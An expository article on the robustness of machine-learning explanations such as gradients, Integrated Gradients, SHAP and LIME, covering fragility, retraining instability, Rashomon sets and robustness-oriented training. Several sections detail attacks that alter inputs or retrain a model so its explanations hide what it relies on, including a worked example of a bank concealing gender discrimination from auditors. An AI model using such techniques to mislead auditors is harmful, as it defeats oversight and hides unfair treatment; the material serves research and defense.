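# Robust explanations of machine-learning models: why retraining can change the model being explained, and why combined explanations can contradict one another

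## What it means for an explanation to be robust

A machine-learning model turns an input into a prediction using a formula whose numbers come from training rather than from a programmer. A modern model has far too many of these numbers for anyone to tell from them why it approved one loan applicant and rejected another. An explanation method takes a prediction from the trained model and returns an account of it that a person can read. That account often changes when nothing important seems to have changed. For example, it can change after an imperceptible alteration to the input, a second training run on the same data, or a switch to another explanation method. An explanation that remains stable under such a change is robust to it.

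Most research on the subject concerns feature attributions, which are explanations that give each input feature a score for its part in a prediction. Suppose a bank's model scores loan applicants as follows, with income and debt in tens of thousands of dollars:

$$\text{score} = 2 \times \text{income} - 3 \times \text{debt} + 1 \times \text{years in the job}$$

Suppose a bank scores applicants as 2 × income − 3 × debt + years in the job, and lends to anyone who scores at least 5. The average applicant has an income of 5, a debt of 2 and 4 years in the job, and so scores 10 − 6 + 4 = 8. An applicant with an income of 4, a debt of 4 and 5 years in the job scores 8 − 12 + 5 = 1 and is refused. We can attribute the refusal to the three inputs by multiplying each weight by the applicant's difference from the average. Income contributes 2 × (4 − 5) = −2, debt contributes −3 × (4 − 2) = −6, and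 years in the job contribute 1 × (5 − 4) = +1. These add up to −7, the difference between this applicant's score and the average applicant's, and debt accounts for most of it.

Anyone can check that attribution against the formula. If the bank's deployed model (the trained model whose decisions someone wants to understand) is a neural network, it has no fixed weight for each feature, so each explanation method has to use something else in place of the weights.

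A gradient explanation gives the slope for each feature, which is how fast the output would rise if that feature alone increased slightly. For the linear loan model, the slopes are the weights 2, −3 and 1 for every applicant. But a slope can be zero even when the feature matters. Suppose a function climbs from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, although the input is the only reason the output is 1. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses this example to motivate Integrated Gradients, which averages each feature's slope along the straight line from a neutral baseline, such as a black image, to the actual input, then multiplies that average by the feature's change from the baseline. The resulting scores always add up to the difference in output between baseline and input.

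*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which reveals the input's features one at a time, records how much the expected prediction changes at each step, and averages those changes over every possible order. For a linear model with independent features, SHAP gives exactly the loan scores above. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many altered copies of the input, collects the model's prediction for each, and fits a simple model to the results, with the copies nearest the input counting most. The simple model's weights are the explanation.

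### Faithfulness

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually does. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separated it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that sounds right but has little to do with how the model reached the prediction. Such an explanation may be worse than none. They also argued against treating faithfulness as all or nothing, because any explanation short of the full model loses information and will be wrong on some input. It is more useful to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for its purpose.

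*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) gives one way to measure this, called infidelity. The attribution scores are used to predict how much the output will change for each of a chosen range of changes to the input, and infidelity is the average squared error of those predictions.

### Robust to what?

Input robustness means that the explanation changes little when the input changes slightly and the prediction stays the same. Retraining stability means that it changes little when someone trains the model again, for example with another random seed (the number that fixes the starting weights and other random choices in training). An explanation can also be robust to the choice of method, which means that it changes little when someone uses a different method to explain the same prediction of the same model. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*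 (2024) makes nearly the same distinctions, but its third kind of robustness concerns the settings of a single method. Settings matter in LIME, for example, because it draws a new random set of altered copies of the input on every call, so the explanations from two runs on the same applicant may differ.

Explanation methods can disagree even when each is computed exactly. Suppose a bank lends the smaller of two limits, one based on income and one on collateral. An applicant with an income limit of 1 and a collateral limit of 3 gets a loan of 1. Integrated Gradients, starting from zero on both, gives income all of the credit, because the income limit is the smaller one all along the straight path. SHAP averages over the orders in which the limits can be added and gives each half the credit, because the loan rises above zero only when the second limit is added. Sundararajan and colleagues,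 who proposed Integrated Gradients, called it "somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other".

Lundberg and Lee proved that only one attribution meets their three conditions. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the theorem applies only once someone has chosen a rule for what the model outputs when some features are unknown, and that different rules give different scores.

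For input robustness there are two standard formulas. Write $E(f,x)$ for the explanation of model $f$ at input $x$, and let $x'$ range over all inputs within a distance $r$ of $x$. Yeh and colleagues defined max-sensitivity as the largest change in the explanation:

$$\text{max-sensitivity} = \max_{\|x'-x\|\le r} \|E(f,x')-E(f,x)\|$$

Local stability divides that change by the size of the step that produced it. It goes back to Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*:

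$$\text{local stability} = \max_{\|x'-x\|\le r} \frac{\|E(f,x')-E(f,x)\|}{\|x'-x\|}$$

The name is unfortunate, since a high local stability means an unstable explanation. Max-sensitivity can never exceed local stability times $r$.

Both measures would give a perfect score of zero to a bank that told every refused applicant "debt", whatever the facts. As Yeh and colleagues put it, the optimal explanation by this standard is a vacuous constant. The formulas also do not check that the prediction stayed the same. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) warned in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* that a strict limit on local stability therefore suppresses changes in the explanation that ought to happen when a small change in the input changes the decision. They recommended asking for robustness only as far as faithfulness allows.

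### Why explanations are fragile

A function of one variable is enough to show the problem:

$$f(x) = x + 0.1\sin(50x)$$

The function $f(x) = x + 0.1\sin(50x)$ is a straight line with a small ripple, never more than 0.1 away from the line $y = x$. Its slope is $1 + 5\cos(50x)$, which falls from 6 at $x = 0$ to −4 at $x = \pi/50$, about 0.063. Over the same distance, the output rises only from 0 to 0.063. A gradient explanation would show the feature strongly increasing the output at the first point and strongly decreasing it at the second. With $r = 0.063$, max-sensitivity at zero is 10 and local stability is about 181, whereas both are zero for the line $y = x$.

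Retraining can also change a slope-based explanation sharply while the input stays fixed. Suppose one training run produces $x + 0.1\sin(50x)$ and a second produces $x - 0.1\sin(50x)$. Their outputs never differ by more than 0.2, but their slopes at zero are 6 and −4. Integrated Gradients is much more stable in this example. With a single feature, its score is the output minus the baseline output, so if the baseline output stays fixed, a change of 0.063 in the output changes the score by 0.063.

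Both slopes are correct. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017), Ghorbani, Abid and Zou stressed the same point about their own results, that the gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at each of the two inputs and the fragility belongs to the network. This conflicts with an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg found behind much of the evaluation literature, that a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs. By that test the gradient of $f$ is unfaithful, although it is correct at every point.

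Under the infidelity measure, whether a fragile gradient is also unfaithful depends on how large a change the person asking has in mind. For a step of 0.063, the slope of 6 predicts a rise of 0.38, which is six times the actual rise. Averaging the slope over a whole ripple gives 1, which predicts the rise exactly. For vanishingly small steps, no explanation beats the gradient, but an applicant who wants to know what to do about her debt is asking about a larger change.

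The general rule behind the example is short. Moving from $x$ to $x'$, the slope changes by the second derivative added up along the way. If the second derivative never exceeds some value $H^*$, then

$$\|\nabla f(x)-\nabla f(x')\| \le H^* \times \text{length of the path}$$

or in words, the change in slope is at most the curvature times the size of the input change. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, derived this for networks with any number of inputs, where $H^*$ bounds the size of the whole table of second derivatives, the Hessian. For the ripple, $H^*$ is 250 and the path is 0.063 long, so the slope can change by at most about 15.7. It actually changes by 10.

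Explanations are easier to disturb when the input is an image, because images have so many inputs. For the simplest non-linear model, a weighted sum passed through a curve, Ghorbani and colleagues showed that the relative change in each importance score grows with the weighted sum of the pixel changes. If every pixel value shifts by a tiny amount ε in the direction of its weight, these changes add up. When the weights are equal and the weight vector has length 1, the total is ε times the square root of the number of inputs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so the total is 388ε. In this toy model the same shift also changes the prediction. In deeper networks, the direction that most disturbs the explanation can be at right angles to the one that most disturbs the prediction, so an attacker may be able to change the explanation with little effect on the prediction.

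### Attacks through the input

Ghorbani and colleagues ran the first well-known attack of this kind. They took 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small image classifier, labelled correctly. For each photograph, they searched in 300 small steps for the change that moved the explanation as far as possible without changing the label or shifting any pixel value by more than a set amount. The search worked on gradient explanations, Integrated Gradients and the related method DeepLIFT, though Integrated Gradients was the hardest to disturb. More tellingly, a control that randomly shifted each pixel value up or down by 8, with no search, left on average less than 30% overlap between the 1,000 most important pixels before and after.

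Two years later, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) showed in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* that an attacker can choose the new explanation. They altered a photograph imperceptibly so that its explanation spelled out "this explanation was manipulated", while the network's outputs barely changed.

Both attacks require access to the model's internals. Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, assumed an attacker who sees only predictions and explanations and alters the image only once. Given a photograph of a dog, the attacker finds the class the model ranks second, say cat, and picks the image the model labels "cat" most confidently. The attacker then runs the explanation method on the cat image, keeps the pixel values with the highest positive scores, and blends them faintly into the same positions in the dog photograph. Pesce and colleagues tested this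 on ImageNet images from 500 classes, using a convolutional network (ResNet-18) and a transformer (ViT-B16). As a baseline, they added random noise instead.

The table gives their results when the attacker keeps the top 10% of positive values and blends them in at a weight of 6%. The change in explanation is the sum of all differences as a share of the original explanation, so it can exceed 100%. DeepLIFT SHAP is a fast approximation to SHAP for neural networks.

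| Model and explanation | Explanation change, attack | Explanation change, noise | Confidence change, attack (points) | Confidence change, noise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, gradient | 61.3% | 52.2% | 2.50 | 0.93 |
| ResNet-18, DeepLIFT SHAP | 52.8% | 49.9% | 2.33 | 0.93 |
| ViT-B16, gradient | 75.4% | 40.7% | 1.76 | 0.46 |
| ViT-B16, DeepLIFT SHAP | 109.3% | 56.3% | 2.41 | 0.46 |

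On the transformer, the attack changes explanations nearly twice as much as noise does. On ResNet-18, it changes them only slightly more than noise does and lowers the model's confidence more. The fuller results from Pesce and colleagues are even less favorable to the attack, since noise spread over more pixels changed ResNet-18's DeepLIFT SHAP explanations by 69.9% while changing its confidence by only 2.16 points. Designing the disturbance carefully adds very little for that network, because almost any disturbance changes its explanations. Pesce and colleagues also noticed that ViT-B16 generally keeps its confidence better under disturbance but has more fragile explanations, so a stable prediction doesn't guarantee a stable explanation.

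Someone may have reason to do this on purpose. A refused applicant could alter an application so that the refusal appears to rest on a forbidden feature such as race, and then contest it. The bank has the opposite motive and more power, since it can alter the model itself. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) showed that a model can be altered to hide what it relies on.

Not every explanation may need to be robust. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola raised this doubt themselves after finding a photograph whose explanation changed drastically while the model's confidence went from 0.7308 to 0.7307. If an engineer is debugging the model and wants an exact trace from output to input, the explanation should include the model's small fluctuations, because they are part of what it does. If the aim is to learn about what the model predicts, they argued, the explanation should include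 only what the model uses consistently across similar inputs, and may need to vary less than the model itself.

Researchers can make explanations steadier in two main ways. They can retrain the model so that its slopes, and therefore its explanations, change less from one input to the next. They can also combine many explanations into one, either from several methods applied to one model or from several trained models. Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, described the choice between fixing the model and fixing the explanation method as an open debate.

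## When two models count as the same

Retraining a model to make its explanations more stable produces a different model. Explaining the new model tells us about the old one only if the two are the same in some sense, and "the same" can mean at least four things. From strictest to loosest, two models can have the same weights, compute the same function on every possible input, give the same outputs on real data, or reach the same accuracy. For nearly all explanation methods, models with the same weights or the same function should get the same explanation. Models that only agree on real data or have equal accuracy may need different explanations, yet equal accuracy is often all that anyone checks after retraining.

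### Same weights and same function

Two copies of the same weights are the same model, so an exact explanation of one also applies to the other. A bank's printed explanation may still vary, because most software estimates SHAP by sampling. To work out what the model would predict without knowing an applicant's income, the software fills in incomes from a random sample of other people, and a different sample gives different scores. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured this effect on a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, using samples of 100 people and a single trained transformer. When they explained the same prediction twice, the top feature changed in 42.9% of comparisons. On two smaller datasets, the top feature stayed the same in about 96% of runs. They recommend reporting the spread over repeated runs instead of one result.

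Two networks with different weights can also compute the same function. Swapping two hidden units along with all their connections reorders the weights but doesn't change any output. Gradients, Integrated Gradients and exact SHAP scores depend only on the function, so they are the same for both networks. Sundararajan and colleagues required attribution methods to give identical results for such networks, and pointed out that DeepLIFT can violate this requirement because it works through the network's internal layers.

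Being almost the same function is a much weaker condition than being the same function. The rippled function $f(x) = x + 0.1\sin(50x)$ from the first section stays within 0.1 of the plain line $g(x) = x$, but their slopes differ by up to 5. Bringing the outputs closer together doesn't necessarily bring the slopes closer. The function $x + 0.001\sin(50{,}000x)$ stays within 0.001 of the line, but its slope differs from the line's by up to 50.

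A limit on curvature does help. Let $h$ be the difference between two models with one input. Suppose that $h$ always lies between $-\delta$ and $\delta$, that its second derivative never exceeds $H$ in size, and that its slope at some point is $s > 0$. The slope needs a distance of at least $s/H$ on either side to fall to zero, so $h$ must rise by at least $s^2/H$ over that stretch. But $h$ has room to rise by only $2\delta$. Therefore

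$$s \le \sqrt{2\delta H}$$

For $f$ and $g$, $\delta$ is 0.1 and $H$ is 250, so the slopes can differ by at most about 7.1. The argument works only if the two models agree along the whole stretch, including at inputs that no real applicant would supply.

### Same outputs on real data

In *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, Anders and colleagues showed how much freedom a model has when it only needs to match another on real data. Their example is a bank that discriminates against women. Its model adds up

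$$\text{score} = 0.9 \times \text{gender} + 0.1 \times \text{income}$$

where gender is 1 for men and −1 for women, and income runs from 0 to 1. A standard S-shaped curve then turns the score into a probability of approval. With an income of 0.5, a man scores 0.95 and a woman −0.85, which give probabilities of about 72% and 30%. The gradient explanation of the score is the pair of weights, so it exposes the bank: gender accounts for 90% of the total.

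Now the bank adds each applicant's taxes as a third input. In the example everyone pays 40% of income in tax, so 0.4 × income − taxes is zero for every real applicant, and the bank can add that quantity to the score with any weight it likes. With a weight of 1,000 the score becomes

$$0.9 \times \text{gender} + 400.1 \times \text{income} - 1000 \times \text{taxes}$$

The woman with an income of 0.5 pays 0.2 in tax and scores −0.9 + 200.05 − 200 = −0.85, exactly as before. No real applicant gets a different decision, but gender's share of the gradient explanation falls from 90% to less than 0.1%. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero also understates gender's role, giving this woman scores of −0.9 for gender, 200.05 for income and −200 for taxes. An auditor might be suspicious of two very large scores that nearly cancel. A weight of 10 would be less conspicuous and would still cut gender's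 share of the gradient to 6%.

The general theorem from Anders and colleagues replaces the tax rule with a curved surface called the data manifold. It assumes that real data lie on this surface, which has $d$ dimensions and sits inside an input space with $D$ dimensions, where $d$ is much smaller than $D$. Photographs of shoes, for instance, vary in shape and shade, but almost any random change to the pixels produces an image that no camera would record.

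1. At any data point, $d$ directions run along the surface and $D-d$ lead off it. Two classifiers that agree on the surface must have the same slopes along it, but their slopes off it can differ.
2. Choose local coordinates in which the surface is flat. Write $u$ for an input's position along the surface and $t = (t_1, \dots, t_{D-d})$ for how far it lies off the surface in each remaining direction, so that $t = 0$ for real data. Take the original classifier $g$ and any slopes $v_j(u)$ that an attacker wants in the off-surface directions, and define

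$$\tilde g(u,t) = g(u,0) + v_1(u)\,t_1 + \dots + v_{D-d}(u)\,t_{D-d}$$

3. On the surface the added terms are zero, so $\tilde g$ and $g$ give the same output there. The slope of $\tilde g$ in off-surface direction $j$ is $v_j$.
4. A curved surface may need many such patches. Smooth weights that add up to 1 everywhere blend them into one function without disturbing the outputs or the chosen slopes on the surface.
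5. Set each $v_j$ to the matching score in a target explanation $h^t$, and scale all scores to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. The $D-d$ off-surface scores then match the target exactly, and each of the other $d$ has a squared error of at most 1.

The mean squared error between the new classifier's explanation and the target is therefore at most $d/D$. Training, validation and test errors don't change. Anders and colleagues proved the same bound for two other methods, the gradient multiplied by the input and a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes scores backwards through the network.

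For images of handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels, they estimated $d$ at 30, which puts the bound at 0.038. Because this bounds the mean squared error, it still allows a typical error of about 0.2 per score on a scale only 1 wide. The proof also uses coordinates that follow the surface, and the bound can fail in raw pixels. Suppose two inputs are always equal in real data, the original slopes are (0.5, 0.5), and an attacker wants (−0.5, −0.5). Any classifier that agrees with the original on the data must have slopes that add up to 1. The closest the attacker can get to the target is the original explanation, whose mean squared error of 1 exceeds the bound of $d/D = 1/2$. So an attacker can add almost anything to an explanation but can't reverse the part that the data determine.

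For a real neural network nobody can write $\tilde g$ down. Anders and colleagues instead started from a copy of the original network and trained it further to minimize

$$\mathcal L = \sum_i \|g(x_i)-\tilde g(x_i)\|^2 + \gamma \sum_i \|h_{\tilde g}(x_i)-h^t\|^2$$

where $h_{\tilde g}$ is the explanation of the altered network. The first sum penalizes any change in the outputs and the second any departure from the target explanation, with $\gamma = 4$ setting the balance. Their target was a picture of the number 42. On test images that the altered networks had never seen, the explanations resembled the 42 with a structural similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical. The most any altered network lost was 0.13 percentage points of accuracy on handwritten digits and 0.24 on pictures of clothing. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the loss was between 0.4 and 0.9 points, so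 "the same outputs" was only approximately true there.

### Whether real data lie on a surface, and what projection costs

The evidence for the manifold assumption is thin. For digits and clothing, Anders and colleagues fitted a flat plane through each image's nearest neighbours and found that 30 dimensions were enough to rebuild the images well. This failed on CIFAR-10, because an image's nearest neighbours were pictures of other things. They switched to an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a short code and rebuilds the image from it. But everything an autoencoder rebuilds from a short code lies on a low-dimensional surface, so using one assumes that the data lie near such a surface and can't test whether they do.

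Real data are also noisy, so an extreme manipulation can noticeably change the model's outputs. If one man's taxes are 0.001 higher than the rule predicts, the bank's term of weight 1,000 lowers his score by 1, from 0.95 to −0.05, and he loses his loan. With a weight of 10, his score moves by only 0.01. The better evidence is that the trained manipulations carried over to test images. Whatever the exact geometry of the data, the networks' slopes had enough freedom for someone to change the explanations.

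Anders and colleagues' remedy is to throw away the part of the explanation that the data don't determine. If $P$ is the projection onto the directions along the surface, the repaired gradient explanation is

$$\hat h_g(x) = P\,\nabla g(x)$$

In the loan example, this means removing whatever part of the weights points in the direction (0, 0.4, −1). The original model and the disguised one then have identical explanations, with gender again ranked highest: 0.9 for gender, 0.086 for income and 0.034 for taxes. However, taxes now get a score even though the original model did not use them. The projected explanation describes what all models that agree on the data have in common, so it doesn't show that the disguised model would make erratic predictions for an applicant with an unusual tax bill.

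Estimating the surface also takes a lot of computation. For CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 pixels wide, it took about 48 hours on four GPUs, and Anders and colleagues described the same task for large photographs as an open challenge. On clothing images, the projected explanations resisted manipulation fairly well, even when they trained a network specifically to manipulate them.

### Same accuracy

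Ordinary retraining rarely gives a model that matches the old one on all real data. What developers usually get is a model that is about as good. The set of all such models is the Rashomon set, a name that goes back to the statistician Leo Breiman. If $L(f)$ is the error of model $f$ on held-out data and $L^*$ is the lowest error that any model in the family $\mathcal F$ achieves, then

$$\mathcal R_\varepsilon = \{f \in \mathcal F : L(f) \le L^* + \varepsilon\}$$

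Nobody can list this set for a neural network, so researchers train many models and keep the good ones.

Equally accurate models can disagree on many cases. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 that differed only in random choices. Accuracy averaged about 86% and varied by less than a percentage point between models, but on up to half of the test images, at least two of the near-best models chose different labels. An image counts even if only one model disagrees with the rest, so the figure grows with the size of the pool. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) gives a general definition of this situation, in which two models are within tolerance on every performance measure on a chosen list but differ by more than some tolerance on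 another measure. Adding performance measures to the list makes the standard for sameness stricter.

For linear models, Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022), in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, worked out how far an explanation can move within the Rashomon set. They used ridge regression, which minimizes squared error plus a penalty of $\alpha$ times the squared size of the weights. If the features are independent, the weight of feature $k$ can lie anywhere in an interval of width

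$$2\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{\overline{x_k^2}+\alpha}}$$

centred on its best value, where $\overline{x_k^2}$ is the average square of the feature. Take a feature with an average square of 1, no penalty and $\varepsilon = 0.01$. The width is 0.2, so a weight whose best value is 0.05 can be anything from −0.05 to 0.15. Two nearly optimal models can then disagree about whether the feature helped or hurt an applicant.

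Correlated features widen the interval. For two features with variance 1, correlation $\rho$ and no penalty, the interval grows by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, which is about 7 when the correlation is 0.99. When the correlation is exactly 1, the interval has no limit. Income and taxes in the loan example are perfectly correlated, which is why the bank could put a weight of 1,000 on a difference between them. Ordinary training selects a model from the same range, though not in order to hide anything.

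### What ordinary retraining does to explanations

An early measurement came from medicine. Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, trained a standard image network, DenseNet-121, several times to detect edema (fluid build-up) in about 77,000 chest X-rays. Only incidental choices such as the random seed differed between runs, and accuracy stayed near 76%. To compare two of the resulting models, they trained a simple classifier to look at an explanation and guess which model it belonged to. If the classifier guesses correctly a fraction $M$ of the time, the consistency of the pair is

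$$1 - 2\,|M-0.5|$$

so pure guessing gives 1 and perfect identification gives 0. Average consistency was 33% for SHAP and 17% for Integrated Gradients.

The 33% means that the classifier identified the right model about 83% of the time, not that 33% of the explanations matched. A tiny but regular difference, such as a slightly higher score on one background pixel, could reduce consistency to zero even if a doctor saw no difference between the two explanations. Watson and colleagues also compared explanations across all X-rays, including those on which the two models may have disagreed. On handwritten digits, several kinds of neural network had consistencies between 0 and 7%, while a support vector machine, an older method whose training has a single best solution, reached 94%.

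Brunet and colleagues used a measure closer to what a loan applicant would see. On each of three datasets about credit and car insurance, they trained 408 combinations of model type and settings with three random seeds each, and kept the best 3% of the 1,224 models. They also trained the best combination 100 times with different seeds. They computed SHAP scores for 1,000 people under every model, using the same random samples each time so that sampling error couldn't cause differences. The table gives the chance that two models from the same group differ on a person's three most important features. A "different top three" means that the features or their signs differ. A "reversal" means that a feature in either model's top three raises the predicted risk in one explanation and lowers it in the other.

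| Dataset | Different top three, new seed only | Different top three, best 3% of models | Reversal, new seed only | Reversal, best 3% of models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Credit Card | 51.1% | 79.4% | 2.3% | 36.5% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 35.6% | 59.9% | 2.4% | 11.1% |
| Safe Driver | 43.4% | 76.6% | 0.2% | 13.0% |

A new seed often changed which features were in the top three, though some of those changes must be swaps between a third and a fourth feature with nearly equal scores. It seldom reversed a feature's effect. Reversals became common when the model type or settings could also change, and a company that rebuilds its model from scratch may well change both.

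Agreement on a prediction did little to ensure agreement on its explanation. On two of the three datasets, how much the models disagreed about a person's risk was almost uncorrelated with how much their explanations disagreed (correlations between −0.17 and 0.23). On the third, Give Me Some Credit, people with more uncertain predictions tended to have less consistent explanations. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared models that made identical predictions and found that their explanations still attributed those predictions to different features in more than a third of cases. The differences between linear models and models built from decision trees were systematic and appeared with both SHAP and LIME.

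In *EvoXplain*, Bensmail (2026) asked whether such explanations scatter at random or fall into groups. For each of ten random splits of a breast cancer dataset, Bensmail trained 1,000 logistic regressions and averaged each model's SHAP scores into one list of feature importances. The lists formed two separate clusters in every split, with almost no difference in accuracy between them. The same happened with COMPAS, a dataset of about 7,200 criminal defendants. Despite their similar accuracy, models from different clusters sometimes disagreed widely about individuals. For one malignant tumour, typical models from the two clusters gave probabilities of malignancy of 0.72 and 0.04.

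The runs in these clusters differed only in regularization strength, a setting that controls how firmly training holds the weights near zero. Random seeds played no part, because the training procedure for the logistic regressions has no randomness. When Bensmail fixed the regularization strength, all 1,000 runs fell into a single cluster. Bensmail argues that the setting still can't account for the clusters, because both contain runs from the whole range of strengths. This is hard to reconcile with the mathematics. On fixed data, this kind of logistic regression has exactly one solution for each strength, and the solution changes smoothly with the strength, so runs with nearly equal strengths should have nearly equal explanations. The safer conclusion is that a routine choice of setting can change an explanation substantially without reducing accuracy.

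How much a neural network's explanations change after retraining depends partly on the source of randomness. Apicella and colleagues varied the starting weights, the order of the training data and dropout (the random switching-off of units during training) one at a time, and compared explanations only where two models predicted the same class. On three tabular datasets, the models' most important features generally overlapped least when the starting weights differed. The source of randomness made less difference on images, but the image models also had a different architecture, so the reason is unclear from this experiment.

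The effect is weak on some datasets. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, trained 85 models on house prices and 85 on wine quality, then kept the 16 house-price models and 27 wine models whose error was within 15% of the best. Pairs of these models had different top features in only 10 to 12% of comparisons with SHAP, and in 3% or fewer with LIME. When the SHAP explanations differed, Spieker and colleagues altered the features to test whether each model was more sensitive to its own top feature than the other model was. The models failed this test in about seven cases out of ten, so some of the disagreement may come from SHAP and not from the models.

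The amount of training data also seems to matter. Hwang and colleagues found that retraining generally changed SHAP scores more than resampling did on small datasets, and less on large ones. *Can we Agree?* (2023) also found that the explanations of equally good models agreed more as the sample grew, although better performance didn't always mean closer agreement.

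## How retraining makes explanations robust

Ordinary training corrects a network only for its wrong outputs, so its slopes are free to change sharply from one input to the next. To get steadier explanations, researchers add a second term to the quantity that training minimizes:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\big[\,\ell(x,y;\theta)+\lambda\,\Omega(x;\theta)\,\big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, and the prediction loss $\ell$ measures the error on an input $x$ whose correct answer is $y$. The penalty $\Omega$ measures how unstable the explanation is near $x$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. Anders and colleagues disguised a model using a loss with the same two parts, but their penalty pulled the explanation towards a chosen picture.

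Suppose the training data exactly follow the rippled function from the first section, $x+0.1\sin(50x)$, and let $\Omega$ be the largest change in slope within 0.063 of each input. A model that fits the ripple has no prediction error, but its penalty is at least 5 everywhere. The line $y=x$ has an average squared error of 0.005 and no penalty. The line therefore has the lower total for any $\lambda$ above 0.001, so training removes the ripple even though the data contain it. Penalizing changes in slope pushes the function towards a linear one near the training inputs, or towards a constant if the penalty is on the slope itself.

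Training can start from random weights ("from scratch") or from an existing model's weights ("fine-tuning"). All the penalties below are designed to improve input robustness. None of them compares two training runs, so a low penalty does not guarantee retraining stability.

### Penalties on the explanation

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, penalized the worst change in Integrated Gradients near each training input:

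$$\ell(x,y)+\lambda\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\|\mathrm{IG}^{\ell}(x,x')\big\|_1$$

Integrated Gradients here starts from the original image $x$ instead of a black one and explains the loss instead of a class score. It divides the change in loss from $x$ to the altered image $x'$ among the pixels. The penalty is the sum of the absolute values of those shares.

Ignoring the signs is what separates this method from adversarial training, which trains on inputs altered to make the model err. Suppose an alteration adds 5 to the loss through one pixel and removes 5 through another. The loss is unchanged, so adversarial training has nothing to correct, but the penalty is 10. Chen and colleagues proved that if the signs are kept and $\lambda$ is 1, the objective becomes

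$$\ell(x)+\max_{x'}\,[\ell(x')-\ell(x)]=\max_{x'}\ell(x')$$

which is exactly adversarial training. For one-layer models such as logistic regression the two methods coincide, because the worst alteration moves every feature in the direction that raises the loss and nothing cancels. They also showed that using a single slope in place of the whole average gives an older method, a penalty on the size of the input gradient.

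In each training step, the program first searches for the altered image with the largest penalty, taking 40 small steps for handwritten digits. It then holds that image fixed and adjusts the weights. Both the search and the adjustment need second derivatives, because Integrated Gradients is an average of slopes. This made training unstable in deeper networks, and the penalty never became small. On handwritten digits, it was still 10 to 20 when training stopped, while the prediction loss was about 1.

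The results also depended on the number of slopes in the average. Chen and colleagues tried ten values, from 10 to 100. The overlap between the most important pixels before and after an attack ranged from 60% to 71%, with no clear trend, and their main results use the best value. The most precise average, with 100 slopes, gave the lowest overlap, 60%, which is below the 63% that adversarial training achieved. The other nine values beat adversarial training, so the advantage is probably real but smaller than the main results suggest. Chen and colleagues describe training their models from scratch.

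Singh, Kumari and colleagues (2019), in *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment*, took a less direct route with a method they call ART. They trained the gradient to resemble the image. If $g(x)$ is the gradient of the correct class's score, then

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|\;\le\;2\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\|g(x+\delta)-(x+\delta)\|+\varepsilon$$

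The distance between the two gradients is at most the sum of three distances: from the first gradient to its image, from that image to the altered image, and from the altered image to the second gradient. If all three are small, the gradients must be close too. However, stable explanations don't have to resemble their inputs. The linear loan model has the same slopes for every applicant, so its explanations are perfectly stable without resembling any applicant.

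ART measures resemblance by the angle between the gradient and the image. Let $d(g,x)$ be 1 minus the cosine of that angle, let $g^y$ be the gradient for the correct class, and let $g^{i^*}$ be the gradient for the highest-scoring wrong class. The penalty is a triplet loss, so called because it compares three things:

$$L_{\text{attr}}=\log\!\big(1+e^{-(d(g^{i^*},x)-d(g^y,x))}\big)$$

When both gradients resemble the image equally, the penalty is $\log 2$, or 0.69. If the cosine similarity between gradient and image is 0.6 for the correct class and 0.1 for the wrong one, the penalty falls to 0.47. ART searches for a nearby image that makes this penalty large, then trains the model on that image with both the prediction loss and the penalty. Because the prediction loss is computed on the altered image, ART includes something close to adversarial training.

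Many networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A network of these units computes a function made of flat pieces, so its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere and provide no useful signal for training. Singh and colleagues therefore used a smooth approximation to ReLU to compute the penalty, and ordinary ReLU for the prediction loss.

On CIFAR-10, ART raised the overlap of the most important pixels under attack from 40% to 93%, but lowered accuracy from 95.3% to 89.8%. Adversarial training reached an overlap of 69%. On photographs of house numbers, ART hardly changed accuracy, but the overlap rose only from 60% to 61%. Robustness improved as $\lambda$ increased to about 0.75, while accuracy declined. The algorithm updates a classifier's weights, so in principle it could fine-tune an existing model as well as train a new one.

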